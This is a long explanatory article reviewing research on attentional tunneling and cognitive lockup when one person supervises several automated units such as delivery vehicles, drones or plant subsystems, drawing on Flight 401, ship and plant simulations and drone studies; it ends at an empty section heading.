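# Attentional tunneling in fleet supervision: fixation on one unit and neglect of the rest

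## What is attentional tunneling when one person supervises many machines?

Attentional tunneling is the tendency to keep attention on one thing for too long while something else that matters goes unchecked. Most research on it concerns pilots, but it can also arise when one person supervises several machines that mostly run themselves, such as inspection drones, delivery robots or software agents.

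In an invented example, one operator supervises eight delivery vehicles. Vehicle 3 stops behind a badly parked van and cannot find a way round. The operator opens its camera view and backs the vehicle up, then tries the left side, meets a kerb and tries the right, which takes six minutes in all. Two minutes in, vehicle 7 also stops, halfway across a driveway, and its marker on the overview map turns from green to amber. The map is in plain view, but the operator doesn't look at it until vehicle 3 is moving again. By then vehicle 7 has been stopped for four minutes.

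### The definition and its two tests

Under the usual definition, from the engineering psychologist Christopher Wickens, a person tunnels by attending to one channel of information, one diagnosis or one task goal for "longer than optimal", given the expected consequences of missing events on other channels, ignoring other explanations or leaving other tasks undone. Begault, Christopher and colleagues (2016) quote the definition in full in *A Touchpad-Based Method for Inducing Attentional Tunneling*, and later writers often credit it to a 2009 paper by Wickens and Alexander. Wickens (2005), in *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management*, treated tunneling as one cause of breakdowns in how people manage several tasks. For a fleet, the channel is usually a unit, one of the vehicles, robots or agents under supervision. The diagnosis also matters, because an operator who is sure that the van is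 the obstacle may never ask whether vehicle 3 has a dirty sensor.

Attention to one machine counts as tunneling only if it lasts "longer than optimal", and the optimal length depends on the expected cost of neglecting the others. That cost is the chance that something goes wrong elsewhere, multiplied by the damage if nobody notices.

Some arithmetic shows how the two fit together. Suppose that a look round the other seven vehicles takes *s* minutes, including the time to get back into the repair, and that each minute of delay to vehicle 3 costs *a*. Each of the others breaks down silently *r* times a minute on average, and each minute that a breakdown goes unnoticed costs *b*. An operator who looks round every *T* minutes then pays, per minute of repair work, roughly

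*as*/*T* + 7*rbT*/2.

The left-hand term is the extra delay to vehicle 3. The right-hand term follows because about 7*rT* breakdowns happen between looks, and each waits *T*/2 minutes on average before the operator sees it. The total is smallest when *T* = √(2*as*/7*rb*).

If a look at the other vehicles takes 15 seconds, each vehicle breaks down once an hour, and delay is equally harmful for every vehicle (*a* = *b*), the best interval between looks is about two minutes, and six minutes without one is far too long. If each vehicle breaks down only once every ten hours, the best interval is about six and a half minutes, so six minutes is not too long. If vehicle 3 is stuck on a railway crossing, making delay to it twenty times as harmful, the best interval is over nine minutes even with hourly breakdowns. The same fixation is therefore an error only when checking the other vehicles would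 have reduced the total harm from delay.

This simplified sketch assumes that there are no alarms, that a breakdown takes no time to fix once somebody sees it, and that the operator knows the rates. *Executive Control*, a chapter of the textbook *Applied Attention Theory*, describes a model by Freed from 2000 that includes more of the factors that should govern a switch. In this model, the choice depends on each task's importance, its duration, the penalty for switching to it, and its urgency, which is the slack left before it is too late to start. A four-minute task due in five minutes has one minute of slack. The model describes what people should do, and when the chapter appeared, researchers had apparently not fully tested how closely people follow it.

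The definition also doesn't specify whose expectation counts. An operator who wrongly believes that the vehicles almost never fail silently may stay focused on one vehicle for exactly as long as that belief justifies. An observer who knew the true failure rates would call this tunneling, but the operator would not. The best-known case has the same ambiguity.

### Flight 401

On the night of December 29, 1972, an Eastern Air Lines Lockheed L-1011 with 176 people aboard was approaching Miami when the green light that confirms the nose wheel is down and locked did not come on. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973), the crew climbed to 2,000 feet, engaged the autopilot and began working on the light. The first officer removed the lens assembly and jammed it while putting it back. The captain tried to help and sent the second officer below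 the flight deck to check the wheel by eye. Meanwhile, the autopilot had stopped holding altitude, perhaps because a pilot leaned on the controls, and small reductions in power let the aircraft descend.

A pair of burned-out bulbs absorbed the crew's attention for about four minutes. During that time, at 23:40:38, a half-second chime signaled that the aircraft was 250 feet off its selected altitude, but nobody in the cockpit commented on it. The first officer noticed that something was wrong with the altitude seven seconds before the aircraft hit the Everglades at 23:42:12. Ninety-nine people died in the crash, and two survivors died later.

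By an observer's estimates, this is about as clear as tunneling gets. A glance at the altimeter takes a second or so and would hardly have delayed work on the bulb, and neglecting it led to the loss of the aircraft. But the crew had engaged the autopilot to free themselves to work on the problem, and the NTSB wrote that pilots in general were coming to rely too much on such equipment. If the crew believed the autopilot was holding 2,000 feet, they would have seen almost no risk in not looking.

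Flight 401 was one aircraft with several people in the cockpit, so it provides little direct evidence about one person supervising many units. The approach controller, who had five other flights to handle, had the job closest to fleet supervision that night. The controller saw a reading of 900 feet for Flight 401, asked how things were coming along, got an untroubled reply and went back to the other flights. Altitude readings on that radar were sometimes wrong for up to three sweeps, so a single odd value was weak evidence of a problem. Moving quickly between units can also fail, because the supervisor may leave one before finding out what is wrong with it.

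In process control, the running of industrial plants, researchers call what happened in the cockpit "cognitive lockup", the tendency to handle faults one after another and leave the rest of the system unattended. The term overlaps heavily with tunneling, and *Executive Control* lists troubleshooting among the known sources of tunneling, with Flight 401 as its example. The two are not quite synonyms, because tunneling is detrimental by definition and lockup need not be. An operator who clears faults strictly one at a time shows cognitive lockup, but is tunneling only if looking elsewhere would have been worth the interruption.

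### The vocabulary of fleet supervision

In supervisory control, automation runs the units while a person monitors them, sets their goals and steps in when needed. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) describes drivers, pilots and firefighters as generally moving from doing a single task to monitoring one or more automated ones. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) presents a drone interface for this kind of work in building inspection. The drones follow their inspection routes without help. The pilot watches a three-dimensional miniature of the site through a headset, reroutes drones to improve coverage, and takes manual control when the autopilot cannot cope. The pilot can manually control only one drone at a time, while the rest carry on alone or hold position. This arrangement is sensible, but it ties the pilot to a single drone during the most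 demanding part of the job.

Interaction time is how long the operator must spend on a unit to bring its performance back to an acceptable level, which was six minutes for vehicle 3. Neglect time is how long a unit can be left alone before its performance falls below that level. It depends on the machine and its surroundings. *Executive Control* points out that a large aircraft in still air tolerates longer neglect than a light one in turbulence. Researchers use these two quantities to estimate fan-out, the number of units one person can handle. Wait time is how long a unit goes without help it needs, which was at least four minutes for vehicle 7. Moving between units also takes time and reduces accuracy, which is called the switch cost. The same chapter reports delays of more than a second when pilots alternated between two simulated unmanned aircraft, which is short compared with the six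 minutes spent on vehicle 3.

Situation awareness is knowing what the units are doing, what that means and what they will do next. Xu and colleagues measured it by freezing the simulation, hiding the display and asking the pilot how many drones had stopped, what had stopped each one and how many more were likely to stop within the next minute. An operator absorbed in one repair could get all of these wrong. Other problems could cause the same errors, so poor situation awareness alone is not enough to identify tunneling.

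### Overload, boredom, forgetting and missed signals

Overload means that there is more to do than the person can do, however well they divide their attention. In the drone study, six experienced pilots each supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones in seven-minute missions. Their average score on questions about the condition of the drones fell from 0.86 with five drones to 0.63 with ten and 0.61 with fifteen, and their ratings of their own workload rose from 4.2 to 6.3 on a ten-point scale. Yet the pilots did not describe getting stuck on one drone. One spoke of running through a mental checklist again and again as the fleet grew. Another thought that with fifteen drones it was better to give up manual piloting and rely on the automation. The sample was small, and simulated GPS failures became more frequent as the fleet grew, so the study cannot separate the effect of more drones from that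 of more faults. Its scores also do not show whether anyone fixated on one drone for part of a mission. Still, it shows why a drop in performance with fleet size is not, by itself, evidence of tunneling.

Tunneling and overload can also occur together. Lewis (2025) found in *A Comparison of Compellingness Versus Difficulty in Attentional Tunneling Effects* that a task's difficulty did more to produce tunneling than how compelling its display was, and that a task that was both hard and compelling harmed the competing task most. Hard tasks also overload people, so an experimenter who makes unit A harder to fix increases the risk of both tunneling and overload.

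Boredom is nearly the opposite of attentional tunneling. Long stretches of routine monitoring lead people to disengage, and then a rare hazard suddenly demands a great deal of them. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) treats this pattern as a distinctive problem of supervising autonomous vehicles. A bored operator and a tunneled one may both miss vehicle 7, but the bored one was attending to nothing in particular. A remedy that gives bored operators more to do could easily make tunneling worse.

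A supervisor can also neglect a machine by forgetting about it, though discussions of tunneling often overlook this. *Executive Control* describes a fatal 1991 accident at Los Angeles in which an air-traffic controller, who was responsible for many vehicles, positioned an aircraft on an active runway and then turned to several unrelated matters. Another aircraft, cleared to land on the same runway, struck it. No single competing task had captured the controller's attention, but the controller had forgotten to return to the first aircraft.

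Attentional tunneling is distinct from inattentional blindness and inattentional deafness, though it can cause both. Inattentional blindness, as Kennedy (2021) uses the term, is failing to notice a clearly viewable but unexpected event when attention is elsewhere. In a well-known demonstration, many people watching a film of a basketball game miss a person in a gorilla suit. Inattentional deafness is failing to notice an audible sound, which can happen during a demanding visual task. The unheard chime on Flight 401 seems to be an example caused by tunneling. But someone can miss the gorilla while dividing their attention well for the task they were given. An operator can also tunnel without missing a signal, for example by noticing the amber marker, deciding to finish with vehicle 3 first, and then staying on it much longer than that decision justified.

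### What would count as evidence

Tunneling is defined by where attention goes and the harm that results, but experimenters can only record behavior. According to Lewis, the two most common measures are whether a person misses a rare event and whether performance suffers on the other tasks. Begault and colleagues used a version of the second measure. Their participants memorized sequences of colors or numbers on a touchpad while listening for a spoken call sign, and the touchpad gave positive feedback only for the memory task. The experimenters defined tunneling as a significant drop in the number of call signs detected. This measure is clear and repeatable, but it records a consequence of tunneling that several of the conditions above would also produce.

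Grivel, Berthelot and colleagues (2024) used a stricter rule in *Benefits of Zero-Phase or Linear Phase Filters to Design Multiscale Entropy*. They counted an episode only if the person missed an alarm and also did nothing on any secondary task for more than twenty seconds. Their participants worked on a NASA program that simulates several cockpit tasks at once. About half of them had at least one episode, and there were fifteen episodes in all. The inactivity requirement helps because it excludes people who are overloaded but still switching between tasks. The twenty-second threshold is a convention, though, and twenty seconds without attention would not matter for a vehicle that can safely be left alone for ten minutes.

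Nearly all of this work, including recent studies, concerns channels or tasks within one cockpit. For example, in *Attentional Tunneling in Pilots During a Visual Tracking Task*, Van der Burg, Ledegang and colleagues (2024) tested eighteen military pilots to learn whether aiming with a helmet display draws attention away from flying. For a fleet, the evidence has to show that a delayed or missed response on unit B depends on work at unit A. An obvious experiment is to give unit B the same fault at the same moment in several runs. In the first run, unit A is working normally. In the second, the operator is repairing it. In the third, the operator has as much to do as in the second, but the work is spread thinly over the whole fleet. Overload is a poor explanation if responses to B are slow only when the work is concentrated at A, but a sufficient one if they are equally slow in the second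 and third runs. A record of where the operator looked and clicked would help to distinguish a fault at B that the operator didn't see from one the operator saw and postponed.

Even a clear result of that kind would show only that attention stayed on A. To call it tunneling in Wickens's sense, the experimenter also has to quantify the harm from the delay at B and compare it with the benefit of uninterrupted work at A.

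## What happens to the other units when one develops a fault?

The most direct experiments on this question come from process control. People supervised a simulated plant or ship with several subsystems, and the experimenters caused faults in more than one of them. A subsystem plays much the same role in the operator's job as a vehicle in a fleet, because it mostly runs itself and occasionally needs help. While operators worked on one fault, they stopped checking the other subsystems, and they put off dealing with faults elsewhere even when they had seen them.

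### The fault that has to wait

In *Fault management in process control* (1989), the usual source for the definition of cognitive lockup, Moray and Rotenberg had people supervise a simulated thermal-hydraulic system, a plant that heats and circulates fluid, with four subsystems. They recorded the participants' eye movements and control actions. According to *Developing a Model of Cognitive Lockup for User Interface Engineering*, by Mioch, Looije and Neerincx, the faults had to overlap because lockup cannot be observed if the operator has time to deal with everything in turn. One scenario had a single fault in one subsystem, while another added a second fault in a different subsystem before anyone could have dealt with the first. Participants were much slower to turn to the second fault than to the first.

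Moray and Rotenberg attributed the delay to people's limited capacity to process information. Their comparison can't distinguish limited capacity from fixation because it has no condition in which the operator is equally busy with work spread over the whole plant.

During lockup, operators sometimes looked at other subsystems but still delayed acting on them. An experimenter who counted every glance as attention would have scored those subsystems as monitored while their faults continued. Meij (2004) saw something similar in a fire-fighting simulation, where people detected a second fire but left it until the first was out.

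Singh (2025), in *Failure to switch tasks due to cognitive lockup in airline pilots*, describes the same gap in a computer model of a flight crew. The modeled pilot is watching a thunderstorm near the destination when an engine fails. The pilot recognizes the failure but keeps watching the storm for a while before starting on the engine. Singh uses "lockup" to mean the period between recognizing the malfunction and turning to it. In this sense, an operator who never noticed the second fault was not locked up, and Singh suggests that Flight 401 may be a better example of distraction and failed detection. Other researchers use the word more loosely, and Singh calls for controlled studies that separate lockup from attentional fixation.

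Even a record of where the operator looked and clicked can be ambiguous. A long gap between the first look at a fault and the first action may mean that the operator postponed responding or did not take in what was wrong.

Schreuder and Mioch's *The effect of time pressure and task completion* gives a rough idea of the size of the delay in a simple task. Its 46 participants fought fires on a simulated ship by asking questions about each fire and then choosing a treatment. They turned to the first fire in 1.1 seconds on average. When a more urgent fire, worth three times as many points, broke out while they were busy, they took between 4.1 and 5.9 seconds on average, depending on how far they had got with the first one. But part of that delay may come from the software, because each question about an ordinary fire froze the controls for four seconds. A participant who had just asked a question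 when the urgent fire appeared could not respond until the freeze ended. The gap between 1.1 and 4.1 seconds is therefore weak evidence that people were reluctant to switch.

### A quick fix that most people ignored

A late response to the second fault is not necessarily a mistake. Suppose that the repair in hand needs *m* more minutes, that the new fault will take *n* minutes to fix, and that an operator who breaks off loses *c* minutes getting back into the original job. Each minute of delay costs *a* at the first unit and *b* at the second. Switching at once holds up the first repair by *n* + *c* minutes and brings the second forward by *m*, so it pays only if

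*bm* > *a*(*n* + *c*).

In the invented delivery fleet, vehicle 3 needed four more minutes of work when vehicle 7 stopped. If vehicle 7 would take five minutes to free and delay were equally harmful for both, the operator should have finished with vehicle 3 first. Moray and Rotenberg's result alone doesn't show whether their operators handled the faults in a sensible order.

Kerstholt, Passenier and colleagues (1996), in *The effect of a priori probability and complexity on decision making*, ran a more revealing test, because it gave participants a less demanding alternative to a full repair. Participants supervised four independent subsystems of a simulated ship. When a reading drifted, they had to request more information about that subsystem, work out the cause and apply the right correction. The experimenters varied how many disturbances occurred at once and how often each subsystem was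 disturbed. Participants in the middle of one diagnosis could also stabilize another faulty subsystem, which gave them time to diagnose it later.

Mioch and colleagues report that most participants didn't use this option. They carried on with the fault they were investigating and took the others in sequence. If stabilizing takes only *h* minutes, it is worthwhile whenever *bm* > *a*(*h* + *c*), a much easier condition to meet than the one for a full switch. For vehicle 7, the equivalent might be a command to pull clear of the driveway. If the command and the return to vehicle 3 took twenty seconds in all, the operator would delay vehicle 3 by twenty seconds, and the driveway would be clear for nearly four more minutes.

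This is the best evidence in the early experiments that sequential working can be an error, but it doesn't separate attentional tunneling from poor understanding. Mioch and colleagues treat use of the option to stabilize as a sign that a participant understood how a disturbance develops over time. Someone who didn't would have had no reason to stabilize anything, however freely their attention moved. Kerstholt and colleagues also found large individual differences in reasoning ability and strategy, so poor understanding may account for some of the unused opportunities.

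Participants also generally neglected monitoring while diagnosing a disturbance. This is harder to defend as good scheduling, because an operator who has stopped monitoring cannot know whether a more serious fault has begun, and the experimenters had deliberately made faults overlap.

The four subsystems on this ship were also independent, so fixing one did nothing for the others. The operator therefore had less reason to stay with the first fault than in a connected plant, where the second fault could be a symptom of the first and might clear up once the first was fixed.

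### False alarms and ready-made advice

Kerstholt and Passenier (2000) returned to ships in *Fault management in supervisory control*, with two experiments on maritime students. In the first, 39 students diagnosed disturbances that could be real or false alarms. False alarms changed how often the students sampled the subsystems and lengthened the time they took to solve problems. The students also coped poorly when a fault spread from one subsystem to others. Kerstholt and Passenier attributed this partly to tunnel vision, meaning that the students tended to deal with disturbances one at a time.

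Longer problem-solving on one unit can also delay help to others. If an operator works strictly in sequence, every extra minute of interaction time at one unit adds a minute to the wait time of any other unit that already needs help. A false alarm can therefore lose the fleet more time than the operator spends checking the healthy machine.

Thirty students took part in the second experiment, which compared two kinds of software support. The interactive tool required students to enter the values of the symptoms before it displayed a recommendation, while the automatic tool displayed the correct action without this step. Students with the automatic tool took more incorrect actions, even though both tools gave the same advice. After the experimenters removed the tools, the groups performed equally well, but students who had used the interactive tool followed a more structured strategy.

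In this experiment, people who did less of the diagnosis made more mistakes. A wrong action usually means more work on the same fault, so automatic advice may not shorten repairs or leave more attention for the other units. But the reported difference is in incorrect actions, not attention to the other subsystems, so it doesn't establish that either tool made lockup better or worse.

Schreuder and Mioch report that Kerstholt and Passenier suspected poor situation awareness caused lockup. Operators who have lost track of what the automation is doing may not understand the links between subsystems, so they may not see why a disturbance in one subsystem should make them check another. This is plausible for faults that spread, but it can't be the whole explanation, because people also locked up on the 1996 ship, where the subsystems weren't linked.

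### Some operators neglect more than others

Large individual differences like those on Kerstholt's ship also appeared in an experiment with a simulated pasteurization plant, described in *Operators' Monitoring Patterns and Fault Recovery in the Supervisory Control*. The experiment tracked the information operators used and their control actions. Operators who ran the plant well, with and without faults, checked it often, coordinated their control actions and did not fixate on narrow parts of it. Those who coped badly with faults checked it less often and concentrated on a small subset of the variables.

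These differences in monitoring appeared even when the plant was running normally, which suggests that a narrow focus is sometimes a habit that becomes harmful when a fault occurs. Everyone had the same interface and automation, so the experimenters suggested attitudes, motivation and training as possible causes. The evidence is only a correlation, however. A person who doesn't understand the plant might both watch too few variables and make poor repairs, in which case teaching them to monitor more widely would help only a little.

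Jipp (2016), in *Reaction times to consecutive automation failures*, looked for the difference in two basic mental abilities, working memory (holding and manipulating information for a short time) and sustained attention (staying on a task). The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society summarized the study in *Personnel selection, training could mitigate effects of cognitive lock-up in automation operators* (2016). Jipp had 85 students, aged 18 to 39, monitor a simulated flight display and an engine warning display like those of an Airbus A320. The autopilot failed first, then one of three engines.

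Students with better working memory corrected the first failure faster and moved on to the later one faster. The relationship was statistically significant, but the society's summary doesn't give its size. Jipp also found that working memory and sustained attention had more influence on reactions as the failures accumulated. This fits the idea that a second failure is harder because the operator still has the first one in mind. If these abilities only made people quicker in general, the advantage would probably be about the same on each failure. But the engine and autopilot failures always came in the same order, so some of the growth could come from the kind of fault.

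A short study of Dutch naval watch officers, however, found no evidence of a link between memory capacity and cognitive lockup. Vink's *The Full Mission Bridge Simulator, a tool for scientific research* describes the study, in which a lieutenant named Talma combined computer tests with sessions on a simulated ship's bridge. This needn't contradict Jipp. Trained officers probably differ less in memory than students do, which would make a correlation harder to detect, and the two studies may not have measured the same ability. Still, Talma's result makes it premature to choose fleet operators by testing their memory. None of the 85 students was supervising a fleet, and a test based on a modest correlation would misclassify many people in both directions.

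### From subsystems to vehicles

Kerstholt's ship resembles a fleet in that its subsystems were independent, as delivery vehicles mostly are, so a fault in one gave the operator no information about the others. The option to stabilize is also similar to the commands for vehicles that can pull over or drones that can hold position. Some fleet operators will probably neglect such commands while they are busy with another unit, as most of the ship's operators did.

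It is unclear how often operators fixate on one faulty unit and neglect the others. *The effect of task load on the occurrence of cognitive lockup* (2011) tested 16 pilots in a realistic flight simulator and timed how long they took to start on a new, high-priority task. Time pressure, more tasks and greater effort appeared to make lockup more likely, but the paper also describes lockup as rarely observable. Laboratory experiments make faults overlap on purpose, so they can show how people respond to overlapping faults but not how often such faults occur at work. Wickens reviews the statistical and methodological problems of generalizing from laboratory results on attentional tunneling to real mishaps.

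A second fault during a repair is more likely in a larger fleet. If each vehicle breaks down at random once an hour on average, the chance that at least one other vehicle fails during a six-minute repair is about 26% in a fleet of four, 50% in a fleet of eight and 85% in a fleet of twenty. These are calculations of how often an operator could neglect a second fault, not of how often one would. Moray and Rotenberg's plant and Kerstholt's ship had four subsystems each, so these experiments provide no evidence on whether people with twenty units would fixate on one more or less than people with four. They might check the other units more, because they would learn to expect faults.

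Vehicles also move. A tank left alone for six minutes is still where it was, and a few readings may be enough to bring the operator up to date. A delivery vehicle traveling at 15 kilometers an hour covers a kilometer and a half in that time and may have reached a different street with different hazards. The operator has more to catch up on after every absence, which makes neglect more harmful but also makes switching between vehicles harder.

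Another experiment that Vink describes better shows what motion adds. Aarts put 32 experienced officers of the Royal Netherlands Navy alone on a simulated bridge and had each steer an 18,000-ton supply ship by hand up a winding channel at 15 knots. The captain, a harbor pilot and other ships kept calling, and the radio was three meters from the wheel, so officers had to leave the wheel to talk. The assessors graded each mistake by how serious its outcome was and classed the severe ones as cognitive lockup. That makes sense if safety is the concern, but the grades then depend on luck as well as attention, since a minute at the radio that is harmless in open water can do great harm near a sandbank.

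Collisions also fit the simple cost formulas poorly, because the formulas assume that harm builds up steadily, by *b* for every minute of delay. This is reasonable for a late parcel or a slowly overheating tank, but a delay may do no harm for five minutes and then lead to a collision within two seconds. A stopped vehicle may also soon hold up those behind it, even though the vehicles are mechanically independent. On the other hand, a vehicle that brakes reliably for obstacles may be safer to leave alone than a faulty subsystem in a plant. The better the vehicle protects itself, the longer an operator can justifiably stay with another unit.

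Finally, a vehicle usually has a camera. The operators on Kerstholt's ship diagnosed faults by requesting information about a subsystem, whereas a fleet operator may open live video that fills much of the screen and keeps changing. The video could hold attention more strongly than a set of readings, or it could shorten the repair and free the operator sooner. Process-control experiments can't show which effect is larger. Two University of Illinois experiments with simulated drones come closer to the fleet operator's situation.

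## Does a live video feed hold operators in the same way?

The earlier experiment used only one drone, but it gave the operator live video to inspect while faults developed elsewhere on the screen. Wickens and Dixon (2002), in *Workload Demands of Remotely Piloted Vehicle Supervision and Control*, had 18 student pilots fly the drone to a series of buildings while searching the camera picture for camouflaged bunkers and monitoring four gauges for faults. When a gauge drifted into the red, the pilot had to press a button, key in which system had failed and type the drone's coordinates. If the pilot didn't respond, the gauge returned to normal after about 30 seconds.

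When pilots reached a building or spotted a bunker, they put the drone into an automatic circling pattern and zoomed in by up to 100 times. They then reported what they could see, such as how many tanks stood beside a building and on which side. To do this, they had to keep the target in view while the drone circled and work out which way was north. The inspection combined a magnified, moving picture with a hard spatial problem, and a fleet operator might face a similar task when using a stuck vehicle's camera to look for a way out.

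### Inspecting a target with one drone

The experimenters timed faults to begin at particular stages of the flight. Pilots took 7 seconds longer to deal with a fault that began about five seconds into inspecting a bunker than with one that began in routine flight. They took 10 seconds longer when they were inspecting a building, and 3 seconds longer when they were setting a new course, which involved the map and written instructions but no zoomed picture.

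Pilots flew three versions of the mission, two of which gave them extra support. Across all three combined, they detected more than 86% of faults at every stage of flight, so inspection mainly slowed their responses. But in the version without support, detection fell from 85% in routine flight to 72% during bunker inspections. The response times also include misses, which the experimenters scored as 30-second responses. If a typical response took 15 seconds, a 13-point rise in misses alone would add about 2 seconds to the average. The clock ran until the pilot had finished typing, so the times don't show whether pilots noticed faults late or worked slowly.

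The delay is about as long as it would be if pilots finished the inspection before turning to the gauges. Pilots took roughly 15 seconds from the start of the circling pattern to report on a bunker, so about 10 seconds of inspection remained when the fault began. Wickens and Dixon acknowledged that their data did not rule out this explanation. Finishing first could also be sensible, because a pilot who responded after 20 seconds still got credit for detecting the fault. The extra misses are therefore stronger evidence of harmful fixation than the delay is.

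In one of the supported versions, a sound announced each fault and a voice read out the instructions. Pilots detected more faults and dealt with them faster in routine flight and while setting a course. During inspections, the sound made no significant difference to either measure. Wickens and Dixon suggested that inspecting kept pilots from doing anything else, so they either didn't register the sound or chose not to act on it. The evidence for such a complete effect is thin, though, because each mission had only eight faults spread over five stages of flight. Each pilot met only one or two of each kind, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from the sound.

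In the other supported version, pilots typed in their destination and an autopilot flew the drone there. They detected more faults in routine flight and while setting a course, but didn't deal with them any faster. The autopilot also freed their attention for the search, and they spotted 90% of the bunkers that came into view, compared with 66% when steering by hand. It didn't help them detect faults while they were inspecting a target, probably because the drone circled automatically then in every version.

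### Adding a second drone

In *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment*, Wickens, Dixon and Chang (2003) repeated the experiment with a second drone. The abstract reports 24 pilots, but the methods section reports 36, and the statistical tests fit 36. Each pilot flew only one version of the mission, once with one drone and once with two. Each drone had its own screen, joystick and keypad, and the screens were so far apart that pilots usually had to turn their heads to look between them. The experiment also added cash prizes of $10 for the best performer in each group of six pilots and $5 for the runner-up.

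This time, the experimenters measured the time to notice a fault separately from the time to correct it. The table lists the main results from Wickens and colleagues.

| Support | Drones | Faults detected | Time to notice a fault | Bunkers spotted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1 | 85% | 7.2 s | 57% |
| None | 2 | 73% | 10.9 s | 40% |
| Sound alarms | 1 | 92% | 3.6 s | 45% |
| Sound alarms | 2 | 98% | 3.9 s | 28% |
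| Autopilot | 1 | 93% | 8.3 s | 92% |
| Autopilot | 2 | 83% | 11.2 s | 79% |

With two drones, pilots who had sound alarms detected 98% of faults, compared with 73% for pilots without support, and noticed them 7 seconds sooner. Correcting a fault took 9 to 12 seconds in every condition, so the alarms saved time mainly by getting pilots to start sooner.

The alarms now seemed to work during inspections too. Pilots who had them noticed faults almost as quickly while inspecting a target as at other times, with differences of only 2 or 3 seconds between stages of flight, compared with 3 to 11 seconds in the other two groups. There were too few faults to test detection rates separately for each stage. Wickens and colleagues credited the prizes with overcoming the fixation, which would mean that it had been at least partly a choice. But every pilot in the second experiment could win a prize, so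 this explanation rests on comparing two experiments with different pilots.

The alarms covered only the gauges, so pilots had to search the picture to find the bunkers. Pilots with alarms spotted bunkers at a lower rate than those without, though the difference was not significant. Fleet operators would have the same difficulty with a problem that their software can't recognize, such as a delivery vehicle that reports normal readings while it blocks a wheelchair ramp.

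Pilots again found more bunkers with the autopilot. With two drones, they spotted 79% of the bunkers that came into view, compared with 52% for pilots who steered by hand. But the autopilot didn't help them notice faults sooner, and their detection rate fell by 10 points when they had a second drone to manage.

Pilots steered as accurately with two drones as with one, and reported on the buildings about as quickly and accurately. They apparently prioritized what they saw as the main job at the expense of the search. This pattern could come from either overload or fixation, because a second drone doubles the gauges to check and the pictures to search. Wickens and colleagues gave only "a very qualified 'yes'" when asked whether one person could control two drones, and they expected substantial problems with automation that sometimes failed.

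### When both drones needed attention

The two-drone missions also allowed a more direct test of whether work on one drone delayed work on the other. The experimenters picked out the occasions when a task, either a fault or an inspection, began on one drone before the pilot had finished a task on the other.

Under strict lockout, a pilot ignores the second task until the first is complete, so the sooner the second task arrives, the longer the response to it should take. If the first task takes 30 seconds, a second task that arrives after 10 seconds waits for 20, and one that arrives after 20 seconds waits for 10. This should produce a strong negative correlation between arrival time and response time. Wickens and colleagues found a weak positive correlation of 0.13 and concluded that pilots were not postponing the second task until they had finished the first.

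This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the prediction assumes that first tasks all last about the same time. Suppose a first task lasts *D* seconds, where *D* varies, and the second task arrives after *t* seconds. The wait under strict lockout is *D* − *t*, but the pair enters the analysis only if *D* is greater than *t*. First tasks that are still going after a long time tend to be the slow ones and may have much longer to run. If task lengths follow an exponential distribution, the average time remaining is the same however long the task has already lasted, so strict lockout would produce no correlation. The analysis gave similar results for separate pairs of task types, which reduces the problem without removing it, since two inspections of the same kind can also differ in length.

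The same selection affects another finding. Pilots finished the first task sooner when the second arrived soon after the first began, and the correlation between arrival time and time spent on the first task was 0.68. Wickens and colleagues took this to mean that pilots hurried when they saw more work coming. But a second task can arrive a minute into the first only if the first lasts more than a minute, so late arrivals would correlate with long first tasks even if no pilot hurried.

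Total completion times give a better reason to doubt strict lockout. Pilots usually took longer to complete two overlapping tasks than the sum of their average times for each task alone. Finishing one task before starting the other would have taken about as long as that sum, so the extra time suggests that pilots switched back and forth and lost time at each switch. Slow tasks may account for some of the extra time, because a task that is going slowly for any reason is more likely to overlap with another. But the extra time was significantly smaller with sound alarms or the autopilot, and slow tasks alone would not easily explain that difference.

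With alarms, pilots dealt with an inspection on one drone and a fault on the other in less time than the two tasks would have taken one after the other. This suggests that they overlapped some of the work, although there were too few such pairs for a statistical test. Overall, pilots with two drones seem to have alternated inefficiently more often than they became stuck on one. The experiment had only two drones and did not track the pilots' eyes, so it does not show whether people would alternate in the same way between eight or twenty.

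### Vivid displays in the cockpit

Much of the concern about compelling pictures comes from research on two kinds of cockpit display. A head-up display projects flight information onto glass in front of the pilot, so it overlays the view outside. A highway-in-the-sky display shows the planned route as a path or tunnel through a three-dimensional scene, usually on the instrument panel.

*Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) pooled 25 simulator studies of how often pilots missed unexpected events, such as another aircraft on the runway. Pilots flying with a highway-in-the-sky display missed 55% of truly surprising events outside the aircraft, compared with 33% for pilots without one. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Hooey, Wickens and colleagues, 2009) also included less surprising outside events and found miss rates of 45% with the display and 22% without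 it. The two analyses drew on largely the same experiments, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

The evidence on head-up displays is less consistent. Pilots using one missed 36% of unexpected events outside the cockpit, compared with 27% for pilots without one, but there was no reliable difference for events inside it. For truly surprising events, pilots with a head-up display missed fewer (37% versus 48%), though the difference was not statistically significant. This reversal may be due to how the data were pooled, because the group without a head-up display included some pilots using a highway-in-the-sky display.

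The highway results don't isolate the effect of a vivid picture either. The displays were all on the instrument panel and the events were all outside, so a pilot absorbed in any instrument on the panel, however plain, could have missed them. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues tested a computer model against the pooled data, and it produced a similar difference between flights with and without the highway. In the model, the highway attracted more glances because it supplied frequent and valuable information. The researchers chose how frequent and valuable that information was, so the result doesn't prove that information caused the difference, but it shows that the difference could arise even if the picture's realism had no effect.

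An experiment with the event inside the cockpit gave the opposite result. In *Factors Affecting Task Management in Aviation*, Iani and Wickens had 40 pilots fly landing approaches, half with a tunnel display and half with separate instruments and written guidance. On the last approach, a storm on the navigation map changed direction. Afterward, 60% of the pilots with the tunnel said they had noticed the change, compared with 20% of the others.

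The tunnel also made flying much easier. Pilots who used it strayed from the planned route by about 15 meters on average, compared with about 200 meters for the others. Iani and Wickens suggested that the easier task left more attention for the map. Watching the weather was also part of the pilots' job, unlike spotting an aircraft where none should be. The study had only five pilots in each combination of conditions and relied on the pilots' memory of what they had noticed. Even so, the result is a good reason not to assume that a more vivid display always makes people neglect other things. If a clear camera view helps a fleet operator solve a problem more easily, the other units may get more attention.

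### Replacing the video stream with selected images

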